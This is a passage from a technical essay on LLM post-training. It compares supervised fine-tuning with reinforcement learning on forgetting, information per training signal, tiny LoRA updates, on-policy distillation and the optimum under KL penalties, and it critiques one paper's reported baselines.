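| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Models trained with REINFORCE, which used no baseline, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot far less than those trained with SFT. Low forgetting therefore does not require negative weights on wrong answers.

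The replies do not refute the idea of selective updates. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE also makes no update when every rollout is wrong, and its average update is zero when the model is always right. Both properties follow from training on the model's own answers, so the two explanations overlap.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues tests selectivity more directly. Their Self-SFT method is RFT on five answers per prompt from the starting model, so prompts the model cannot solve drop out. After Self-SFT on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B still lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, so leaving out the hardest problems was not enough to prevent forgetting. When the researchers collected new answers from the current Qwen models at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting mostly disappeared.

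### The direction of KL

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh answers by the direction of the KL divergence, which puts the text first in SFT and the model first in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They simulated both objectives with bell curves, one for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single curve, it lost slightly less old knowledge under the SFT objective, where its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64, than under the reinforcement-learning objective, where it fell by 0.70. When the model had two curves, the overlap fell by 0.12 under the SFT objective, while the reinforcement-learning objective moved the new curve into place and left the old one almost intact. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

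*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a model with one old and one new behaviour, SFT on new data alone drives the old behaviour's weight to zero, while a reverse-KL objective, which puts the model's distribution first, can preserve it. But the proof assumes that the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour, which the SFT data lacks. If old examples make up a share λ of the SFT data, SFT gives the old behaviour a weight of exactly λ.

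### Does KL predict forgetting in other experiments?

Self-SFT is a problem for RL's Razor too. By the lemma, correct answers sampled from the starting model follow the always-correct distribution closest to that model, which is how the oracle labels were chosen in the toy task. Training on these answers should therefore cause little forgetting. But in the general-knowledge experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, the KL from the starting model reached 39.3 after Self-SFT and only 4.1 after GRPO. Perhaps two passes over a few samples at a high learning rate taught the model those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

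KL also predicted forgetting less well here. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) across all models, methods and tasks. SFT on outside text moved Llama 3.2 1B further than Self-SFT did, with a KL of 48.4, but the model lost fewer points on other tasks (28.9 compared with 34.6).

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the relevant KL is the one on old tasks. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

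B √(H × KL / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token, measured on old prompts and on text from the old model. KL on new-task prompts can stand in for it only if the tasks are similar enough. The bound is loose for long answers. With B = 1 and H = 1,000, a divergence of only 0.0005 nats per token already allows accuracy to fall by half.

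Luo and colleagues also found more forgetting under reinforcement learning than earlier studies had. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent sets of image problems in turn. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3 per cent immediately after training on each task to 48.5 per cent at the end of the sequence, compared with a fall from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent with SFT. The drop with GRPO was nearly 11 points, about half the drop with SFT. They suggest that earlier tests understated the problem because they used old datasets that may have been in the models' pretraining data.

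In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found a case in which reinforcement learning produced the larger KL but less forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with SFT, then continued with reinforcement learning. The resulting model kept about 68 per cent of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52 per cent after SFT alone. They suggest that preserving these internal circuits may matter more than preserving output probabilities. They measured KL on old tasks, so the result does not directly contradict RL's Razor, and they tested only one model.

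### Learning rates and larger models

A more serious challenge is that careful tuning can remove most of the forgetting from SFT. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, 2026) repeated several of these experiments, choosing learning rates and batch sizes to preserve old abilities as well as teach new ones. On the general-knowledge task, where SFT had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on other tasks by 38.5 points, one SFT setting matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss. On tool use with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the gain on the new task by 1.03 points and the loss on old tasks by 9.27.

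Their main comparison was with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that can see the reference answer guides the model as it writes its own. After tuning both methods on Qwen2.5-7B for the best sum of new and old accuracy, they obtained these changes in percentage points:

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
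|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The on-policy method, SDFT, had a clear advantage only on the bar exam. When performance elsewhere could drop by at most 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, though a bad choice could still cause severe forgetting. The main findings were the same with Qwen2.5-14B.

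These results are hard to reconcile with RL's Razor, since Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings on the same chemistry questions. Both groups found that gaining the last few points of accuracy causes large losses elsewhere. For example, tuning SFT for chemistry alone gained 2.2 more points but lost 7.1 elsewhere. They disagree about how much a model can learn before this happens. Training on a model's own answers makes forgetting easier to avoid, but does not seem to be the only way to avoid it.

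Evidence from two models suggests that the fit between author and model also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for Gemma-3-12B-IT and Qwen3-14B-Base after SFT on answers written by Qwen3-32B. SFT was more prone to cause forgetting than reinforcement learning, but the Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen model, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions unlike the training problems, the Qwen model scored higher after SFT than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

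Even correct text can cause forgetting if its style is unfamiliar. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple classifier that can express each correct answer in several equivalent ways. Supervised training also fits which of these ways the text happens to use, and this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. Exact policy-gradient training from a symmetric start avoids the problem because it treats the equivalent answers alike.

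*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to particular tokens. SFT data contains many "confident conflicts", places where the model is nearly certain of one token and the text has another. The supervised push on the model is close to its maximum at these tokens. They are rare in a model's own rollouts because a model seldom samples tokens it gives low probability. Excluding them from the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested, even though the remaining text still came from outside the model.

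## The view that what matters is how much each signal tells the model

Supervised training gives the model the right token at every position, while a reward is usually one number for a whole answer. Some researchers think this difference in the amount of information explains most of the contrast between the two kinds of training.

Proponents of this view measure information in bits. Learning that an event with probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits of information, so a token's supervised loss, in bits, equals the information the token gives the model.

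### Bits per answer

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the two signals on a question whose answer is a single token. Let p be the pass rate, which here is the probability that the model gives to the right token. A label, meaning the right token itself, provides −log₂ p bits. A right-or-wrong grade provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits, where the first term covers the cases in which the model guesses right and the second those in which it guesses wrong.

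| Pass rate | Bits from a label | Bits from a grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a pass rate of 1 per cent, 99 grades in 100 are "wrong". Because that result is expected, each of them provides only 0.014 bits, while the one "right" grade provides 6.6 bits. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of sampling the right token at least once, whereas a label supplies it immediately.

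The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests the prediction on the toy task of memorising one number between 1 and N. In theory, the number of training episodes needed should not depend on N if the model learns from labels, but should grow in proportion to N if it learns from right-or-wrong grades. The post reports that the results of 60 training runs agreed with the theory.

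Patel also plots the two quantities against the logarithm of the pass rate, assuming that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing. On that scale, grades compare well with labels only in a narrow strip at the right-hand edge. Commenters on his blog doubt the assumption, because scaling laws describe losses or error rates. If the axis showed the logarithm of the error rate instead, the step from 90 to 99 per cent would take up as much room as the step from 0 to 90. The plot therefore doesn't show how much of a training run has a low pass rate. Developers can also partly avoid low pass rates by choosing easier prompts. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that reinforcement learning on base models (models with pretraining only) failed unless the difficulty of the problems matched what the model could already explore.

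### Are the two columns comparable?

In the last row of the table, a grade seems to provide three times as much information as a label, which is odd because anyone who knows the right answer can work out the grade. Some of the same commenters objected that the two formulas measure different things. The label column assumes that one particular token is right, while the grade column averages over whether the model's guess is right or wrong. They also pointed out that with only two possible answers, a grade reveals exactly as much as a label, because a grade of "wrong" means the other answer is right.

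The objection is valid. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1, and A is right. A label provides −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits. A grade provides the same amount whichever answer the model samples, because "right" for A and "wrong" for B both show that A is the right answer.

For a fair comparison with more answers, both columns should be averages over which answer might be right, taking the model's probabilities qⱼ as its beliefs:

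label: −Σ qⱼ log₂ qⱼ

grade: Σ qⱼ h(qⱼ), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

| Probabilities of the possible answers | Bits from a label | Bits from a grade |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 equal | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 100 equal | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 2 equal | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.91 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9, and 100 others sharing 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.42 |

On this comparison, a grade never provides more information than a label, so the apparent advantage of reward at high pass rates disappears, and reward is still far less informative at low pass rates. The two-answer case is also rare in practice, since most answers are many tokens long. In the earlier example of a 100-token reference answer with a probability of 0.8 for each token, the text contains 32 bits, while a grade on a rollout contains at most one.

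Equal information doesn't guarantee equal learning, either. Suppose B is the right answer in the 0.9 and 0.1 case. The supervised push on B's raw score is +0.9. If the model samples A and the grader marks it wrong, a perfect reasoner would conclude that B is right. The policy gradient with a baseline of 0.1 pushes B up by only 0.01, and without a baseline there is no update. Averaged over samples of A and B, the push is 0.09, a tenth of the supervised one. Policy-gradient training does not work by elimination, so the figures for grades are upper limits that the usual algorithms may not reach.

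### Bits per unit of computing

In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord also counts the tokens a model generates to produce an answer. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is roughly the most a model can learn from a token at the start of pretraining. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and Ord puts it at about 3 for most of the run. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per rollout of any length. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Rollouts can be longer than this. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. For software tasks that take a person over an hour, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which leaves less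 than a millionth of a bit per token.

These figures are per token. The gap per hour of computing is even wider, because a network can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to generate a rollout one token at a time.

John Schulman reaches a similar conclusion in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. He estimates that when rollouts are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning provides about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised training. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit. One of his runs used about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset with 32 rollouts each, so its grades contained at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million rollouts, so its limit was 5.3 million bits. A grade provides a full bit only when half the rollouts pass. At a pass rate of 10 per cent, the 320,000 bits would fall to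 about 150,000.

Ord stresses that all these numbers are upper limits, and that a model may use much less information than it receives. He supports the pretraining figure with a rough check. GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, so it had about 3 bits of storage per token. But this check only compares storage with the amount of text, and a network may not fill its storage with useful knowledge.

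### Which bits matter

Training on rewards can work well even if they contain so little information. When Zeng and colleagues used GRPO on about 8,000 problems per model, the GSM8K score of DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 28.4 to 78.5 per cent. One explanation is that nearly all the information in a reward concerns the task, whereas most of the information in a text does not. Ord himself notes that much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has little value to anyone. The floor under the supervised loss also supports this explanation. If only about seven per cent of a strong model's loss is error, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimate implied, then only about 0.2 of Ord's 3 bits per token could improve its predictions of new text, and the rest reflects choices that writers happened to make.

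*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) explains how training could separate the useful part of a signal from the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so only the grades contain new information about the task. Only the features of an answer that affect its grade correlate with the grade. As the model samples new answers, training therefore reinforces those features, while its effects on the others cancel out.

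Suppose a model opens half its answers with "First" and the other half with "Let", and independently checks its arithmetic half the time. Only checking affects the grade. Over many rollouts, each opening is as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so the updates to the openings average to zero, while the updates towards checking add up. Then suppose a supervised text opens with "First" and includes a check. Each choice had a probability of one half, so each adds one bit to the loss, and training reinforces both equally. Several passes over the same text strengthen both habits.

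In a group of only eight rollouts, the cancellation is incomplete, because one opening may by chance appear in more of the right answers. Grades contain less irrelevant information than texts, but each update based on them can still be noisy.

If a reward provides few bits, a small update should be enough to store what the model learns from it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, rank 1 reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million trainable parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits in the MATH grades. In supervised training, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then learnt more slowly, possibly because they had reached their capacity. These results are consistent with rewards providing fewer bits, but the supervised runs also used different data.

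### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

Morris and colleagues went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. LoRA can't shrink below one number for each row and one for each column of every matrix it adapts. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest channels of each original matrix W and trains a short list of numbers v₁ to vᵤ:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

Here U and V contain the singular directions of the strongest channels, Σ contains their factors, and each P is a small, fixed random matrix. The numbers v determine how much of each P to add. Many matrices in the network can share the same v, so the whole update can be reduced to a single number. The main experiments kept two channels per matrix.

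The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K for three passes, with GRPO and four rollouts per problem. The grades could therefore provide at most 90,000 bits. Thirteen numbers in a 16-bit format hold 208. For comparison, they also used SFT on given answers. They tried seven learning rates for each size of update and averaged over three random seeds. These are the accuracies in per cent:

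| Trained numbers | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO. Morris and colleagues conclude that SFT has to store many irrelevant details along with the useful ones, so it fails when storage is limited.

### The missing baseline

The 15-point gain depends on an untrained score of 76 per cent, but a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2. According to the caption, the baselines come from Zeng and colleagues, whose own table gives 88.2 per cent as the score of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model without instruction tuning. The two rows match on all six benchmarks. Morris and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version, so 88.2 is not their model's untrained score.

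They also took the full fine-tuning row from Zeng and colleagues, who again started from the base model. This affects another of their headline results, that training 196 numbers retains 87 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. They calculated that figure by comparing the score of a trained instruction-tuned model with the starting and final scores of a different model.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the model's developers, gives a more relevant baseline of 91.6 per cent on GSM8K for the instruction-tuned model without further training. Against that baseline, reinforcement learning that adjusted 13 numbers gained nothing, and adjusting 120 numbers gained about 3 points. On MATH, the report gives a baseline of 75.5 per cent. In a separate run on harder problems, the model with 13 trained numbers scored 74.6 per cent on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems.

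A smaller model shows the same discrepancy. Morris and colleagues list Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at 76.0 per cent before training and 87.0 after full fine-tuning with GRPO. The developers report 86.7 for the untrained model, and *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reports a separate measurement of 84.6 on 500 of the problems. Most of the 11-point gain could therefore be due to a poor test of the original model.

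The way the software read the answers may explain the low starting score. Morris and colleagues trained their model in a framework called verl. *Algorithm Baselines*, a page in verl's documentation, says that some of its scores count only answers that follow four hash signs, and that a more flexible reading might give higher scores. A correct answer written in another form would then be marked wrong. Nobody has confirmed that this happened here, and different prompts or length limits could have had a similar effect.

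The gap between GRPO and SFT remains after the correction because both started from the same model in the same setup. It is 8 points with 13 numbers and 11 points with 120. But SFT left the model well below the 91.6 per cent that its developers report, so the experiment may mainly measure how easily each signal gets a capable model to answer in the expected way. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights, so that training only has to change the style, for example by making answers longer. Such a change could well need no more than 208 bits.

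The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. All their tests were on mathematics.

### Supervised training on a model's own successes

The SFT runs used answers the model didn't write, so they differed from the reinforcement learning runs in the source of the text as well as the signal. RFT makes a cleaner comparison, because it trains with the supervised loss on the model's own correct answers. If irrelevant details in the loss are the problem, RFT should do worse than reinforcement learning even though both use text the model wrote.

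Ordinary RFT does tend to do worse. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with a small Qwen model, it ended 8 points behind GRPO. A leaderboard, Wizwand's *Mathematical Word Problems on GSM8k (OOD)*, shows a larger gap for Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on problems unlike its training data. Before further training, the model scored 59.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.7, while STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning, lowered it to 31.1. GRPO after STaR raised the score to 68.6, so STaR can't have permanently destroyed the ability. I give this result less weight than Wu and colleagues' because the leaderboard gives few details of the training settings.

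The explanation is less convincing than the observation. A rollout of 1,000 tokens contributes 1,000 terms to the supervised loss, but the model wrote all of them. The only outside information is that the answer passed, which is at most one bit per answer graded. RFT therefore receives no more information about the task than reinforcement learning does. With fresh samples, its update on each prompt points in the same direction as REINFORCE's, so the loss itself can't be what obscures the signal.

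Two other differences are more plausible explanations. RFT often trains for many steps on the same stored answers, so accidental choices in those answers don't cancel out as they would with fresh ones. It also discards wrong answers, and with them the evidence that a habit is equally common among failures. Discarding wrong answers can reduce the gains from training even when the text is fresh. On Chen and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, REINFORCE without a baseline gained far less than GRPO.

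The weighting of tokens also matters. Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives less weight to improbable tokens, many of which may be accidental choices. When Wu and colleagues applied it to the same stored answers, the model outperformed their GRPO run, although that run used small groups. In this one experiment, at least, supervised training on a model's own successes could compete with reinforcement learning without any additional information from the grader.

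### Denser feedback on the model's own text

A model can also receive much more than one bit about an answer it wrote itself. The simplest way is to grade the steps. If a solution has ten steps and a grader marks each one right or wrong, the marks can provide up to ten bits. If the grader reports only where the first mistake occurs, there are eleven possible reports, including "no mistake", so the report can provide up to about 3.5 bits.

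Grading each step helps to assign credit. If a solution has nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth, GRPO with a single grade penalises all ten, whereas step-by-step grades let training reward the nine and penalise only the last. But a grader that can judge unfinished reasoning is much harder to build than a program that compares final answers. A finer scale for the final grade is easier to provide but may help less. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could in theory contain 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few of them.

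On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The model in training, called the student, writes a rollout. A second model, the teacher, then processes the same text and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, usually with the student first:

Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

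One way to do this is to treat log(π_teacher / π) for each sampled token as its reward. Suppose the student gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The reward is −1.95 for A, +1.39 for B and 0 for C. The average push on the three raw scores is

(−0.60, +0.49, +0.11)

compared with (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02) when a grader pays 1 for B and nothing for the others. Even when the student samples A, the size of the penalty reflects how much less probable the teacher finds it, and a rollout of 1,000 tokens receives 1,000 such scores. The teacher also responds to the student's mistakes, as the expert does in DAgger.

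Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) used this method in work that bears directly on the 13-number experiment. They wanted updates of no more than a few kilobytes, but report that reinforcement learning with so few trainable numbers often gave poor results because the reward was too sparse. They therefore trained a teacher without a size limit and used on-policy distillation to transfer what it had learnt to a small TinyLoRA update. The updates had to be small because the underlying paper, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), derives guarantees about performance on new problems from how far the update can be compressed.

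A small update can thus be large enough to store a good solution even when training on a sparse reward takes many rollouts to find it, or fails to find it. Morris and colleagues measured how much storage the result of training needs, whereas Patel, Ord and Schulman estimated how much information arrives during training.

On-policy distillation also separates the source of the text from the density of the feedback, which usually vary together. SFT combines outside text with feedback on every token, and GRPO combines the model's own text with one grade per answer. Distillation combines the model's own text with feedback on every token. Joshi and colleagues' self-distillation experiments therefore compare two dense signals, one on outside text and one on the model's own. The source of the text made a clear difference on the bar exam and hardly any on tool use.

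## What a model trained on both signals is pulled towards

Supervised loss and reward can favour different models even when the text has the same author and the feedback is equally detailed. A model minimises supervised loss by matching its probabilities to the proportions in the text, but maximises average reward by giving only the best-graded answers. According to the fourth view, this difference in aim matters most. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as the contrast between a generative model, which should capture a varied distribution, and a policy, which should choose the best action.

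### Matching and maximising

The claim about the loss follows from the earlier formula, loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q), because training can reduce only the second term. If 70 per cent of texts continue a prompt with X and 30 per cent with Y, the best possible model assigns a probability of 0.7 to X and 0.3 to Y.

The average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is a weighted average of the grades, with the model's probabilities as the weights. It cannot exceed the highest grade, and it reaches that grade only when all the probability is on answers that earn it. So if Y earns 1 and X earns 0.99, a model that maximizes the average reward never writes X.

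Korbak and colleagues point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model tried every possible answer in training, the optimum would still be to always give the single best answer. For example, a model trained this way on requests for a poem about the sea would give everyone the same poem.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result that SFT is a policy gradient with a special reward. Jiang and colleagues conclude from that result that training on both objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective". But the special reward contains the factor 1/π, which changes the aim of training. Averaged over the texts, the reward for each answer is P(y)/π(y), its frequency in the text divided by the model's probability for it. Suppose the frequencies of X and Y are 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the reward is 1.4 for X and 0.6 for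 Y, so X becomes more likely. Once the model's probabilities reach 0.7 and 0.3, both rewards are 1 and the probabilities stop changing. An ordinary grade doesn't fall when the model gives an answer more often, so the best-graded answer can take all the probability.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The objective is then

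J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) allows the two terms to merge:

J = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum Z gives one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term of J does not depend on the model being trained, and the second is highest when the KL divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore π*, the starting model's probabilities multiplied by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescaled to sum to one.

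Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the starting model supplies the prior beliefs and the reward supplies the evidence for updating them. On their interpretation, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also a form of matching, with π* as the target instead of the text. They doubt that reward maximisation explains the method's success at all, because maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model, and other methods of matching a target distribution work without reinforcement learning.

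That argument is weaker now than in 2022. Many recent training runs, including several of the forgetting experiments described earlier, use no KL penalty and still produce fluent models. The formulas describe where training would end if it ran to completion, but real runs stop well before that.

The formula also shows how sensitive the optimum is to β. Dividing π* for one answer by π* for another gives

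π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a commonly used β of 0.001. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely. When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the answers keep their original ratio at any β.

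For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, converts β into a more meaningful number, the pass rate μ of the optimal model. If the starting model has a pass rate of p₀, then

1/β = log [μ / (1 − μ)] + log [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

A model that starts with a pass rate of 10 per cent needs a β of 0.23 to reach 90 per cent, while one that starts at 50 per cent needs 0.45. A β copied from another experiment can therefore have quite a different effect on a new model.

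### Forward and reverse KL as aims

Researchers call KL(target ‖ model) the forward KL and KL(model ‖ target) the reverse KL. Supervised training minimises the forward KL to the text, while reward training with the usual penalty minimises the reverse KL to π*.

The forward KL is large when the model misses something the target contains, and the reverse KL is large when the model writes something very rare in the target. Many researchers conclude from this that reverse KL makes a model settle on one kind of answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, attributes the loss of variety in reward training to reverse KL.

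GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this. If the model is flexible enough to represent the target, both divergences are zero when it matches the target, so the direction doesn't affect the final result. The choice of target matters more. At a low β, the target defined by the objective is itself concentrated on a few answers, and a perfect optimiser would reproduce it.

The direction of the penalty does affect the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the penalty with the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), changes the optimum to

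π(y) = β π₀(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward now sits in a denominator and not in an exponential, which makes a large practical difference.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose X makes up 70 per cent of the text and Y 30 per cent, and a grader gives X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 1. The model starts by producing X and Y in the same proportions as the text.

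With a KL penalty, the optimal probability of Y is

0.3 exp(1/β) / [0.7 + 0.3 exp(1/β)]

The alternative is to add the supervised loss to the reward objective. Training then maximises

w π(Y) + 0.7 log π(X) + 0.3 log π(Y)

where w is the weight on the reward. Moving a little probability from X to Y gains w in reward and 0.3/π(Y) in the supervised term for Y, and loses 0.7/π(X) in the term for X. At the optimum these balance:

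w = 0.7/π(X) − 0.3/π(Y)

For w = 1, the solution is π(Y) = √0.3, or about 55 per cent.

| Objective | Probability of Y | Probability of X | Loss on the text, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss alone | 30% | 70% | 0.61 |
| Reward alone | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 1 | 54% | 46% | 0.73 |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 6.41 |
| Reward plus supervised loss, w = 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.74 |
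| Reward plus supervised loss, w = 10 | 93% | 7% | 1.90 |

A β of 0.1 and a w of 10 give the reward the same weight relative to the other term, so the two methods can be compared. Their results are similar when the reward has little weight and diverge as its weight increases. At a weight of 100, the added loss still leaves X at 0.7 per cent, while the KL penalty leaves it at about 10⁻⁴³.

The first reason is that the KL penalty has a maximum. A model that never writes X has a reverse KL of log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats, which at β = 0.1 subtracts 0.12 from the reward. Moving from 30 to 100 per cent Y adds 0.7, so the penalty is far too small to prevent this shift. The supervised loss, however, contains the term −0.7 log π(X), which grows without limit as π(X) approaches zero.

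During training, the reward pushes X's raw score down by w π(X) π(Y), which shrinks towards zero as X becomes rare. The supervised loss pushes the score up by 0.7 − π(X), which approaches 0.7. The two pushes therefore balance before X vanishes, at a probability of roughly 0.7/w. The KL penalty also pushes X's score up, but that push contains the factor π(X), so it shrinks along with the reward's.

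Both reasons arise because the KL penalty and the supervised loss are computed on text from different sources. Training software estimates the usual KL penalty on the model's own rollouts. At β = 0.1, the optimal model writes X about once in 9,400 attempts, so the penalty is almost never computed on X. The supervised loss is computed on answers from the dataset, 70 per cent of which are X, however rarely the model writes it. It therefore protects only answers that the dataset contains.

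### One signal after the other

Developers most often use the two signals in turn. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that developers of modern reasoning models widely alternate them. In the X and Y example, the later signal determines the result if it runs for long enough. Reward training after SFT raises Y above 30 per cent, which increases the loss. SFT after reward training brings Y back down, which reduces the reward.

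The order of training still matters in practice. *SRFT* (2025) concludes that SFT followed by reinforcement learning works better for reasoning tasks than the reverse. One likely reason is that the reward's updates shrink as the model succeeds. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the average size of the advantage is at most the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a pass rate of p, the average size is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and about 0.02 at 99 per cent. They say SFT, by contrast, keeps updating at the same strength even at convergence. SFT's updates do cancel on average once the model matches the dataset, but a model that has just had reward training doesn't match it, so SFT can undo much of what the model learnt.

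Whether SFT helps the reinforcement learning that follows depends on the model and the supervised text. In *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) trained three models on about 8,500 mathematics problems. They used solutions by DeepSeek-R1 for SFT and GRPO for reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in per cent. "Sum" means adding the two objectives with a fixed weight, and BRIDGE is their method.

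| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | Sum | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.7 | 18.3 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.6 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 40.1 | 49.9 |

Running SFT before GRPO raised the largest model's score by 2.6 points, made no difference for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered the Llama model's score by 2.9 points. On the small Qwen mathematics model that Gan and colleagues tested, GRPO after SFT also did worse than GRPO alone. They think this happened because SFT narrowed the range of answers that GRPO can sample and compare.

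To test how the amount of SFT affects later reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on general instructions, saved copies along the way, and ran identical reinforcement learning on each. After 10 steps of SFT the final scores were close to those of the base model, but after more than 20 steps, out of nearly 800 in a full pass through the data, they were substantially lower. The SFT data was not about mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about SFT on good worked solutions.

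### KL penalties and mixed gradients in practice

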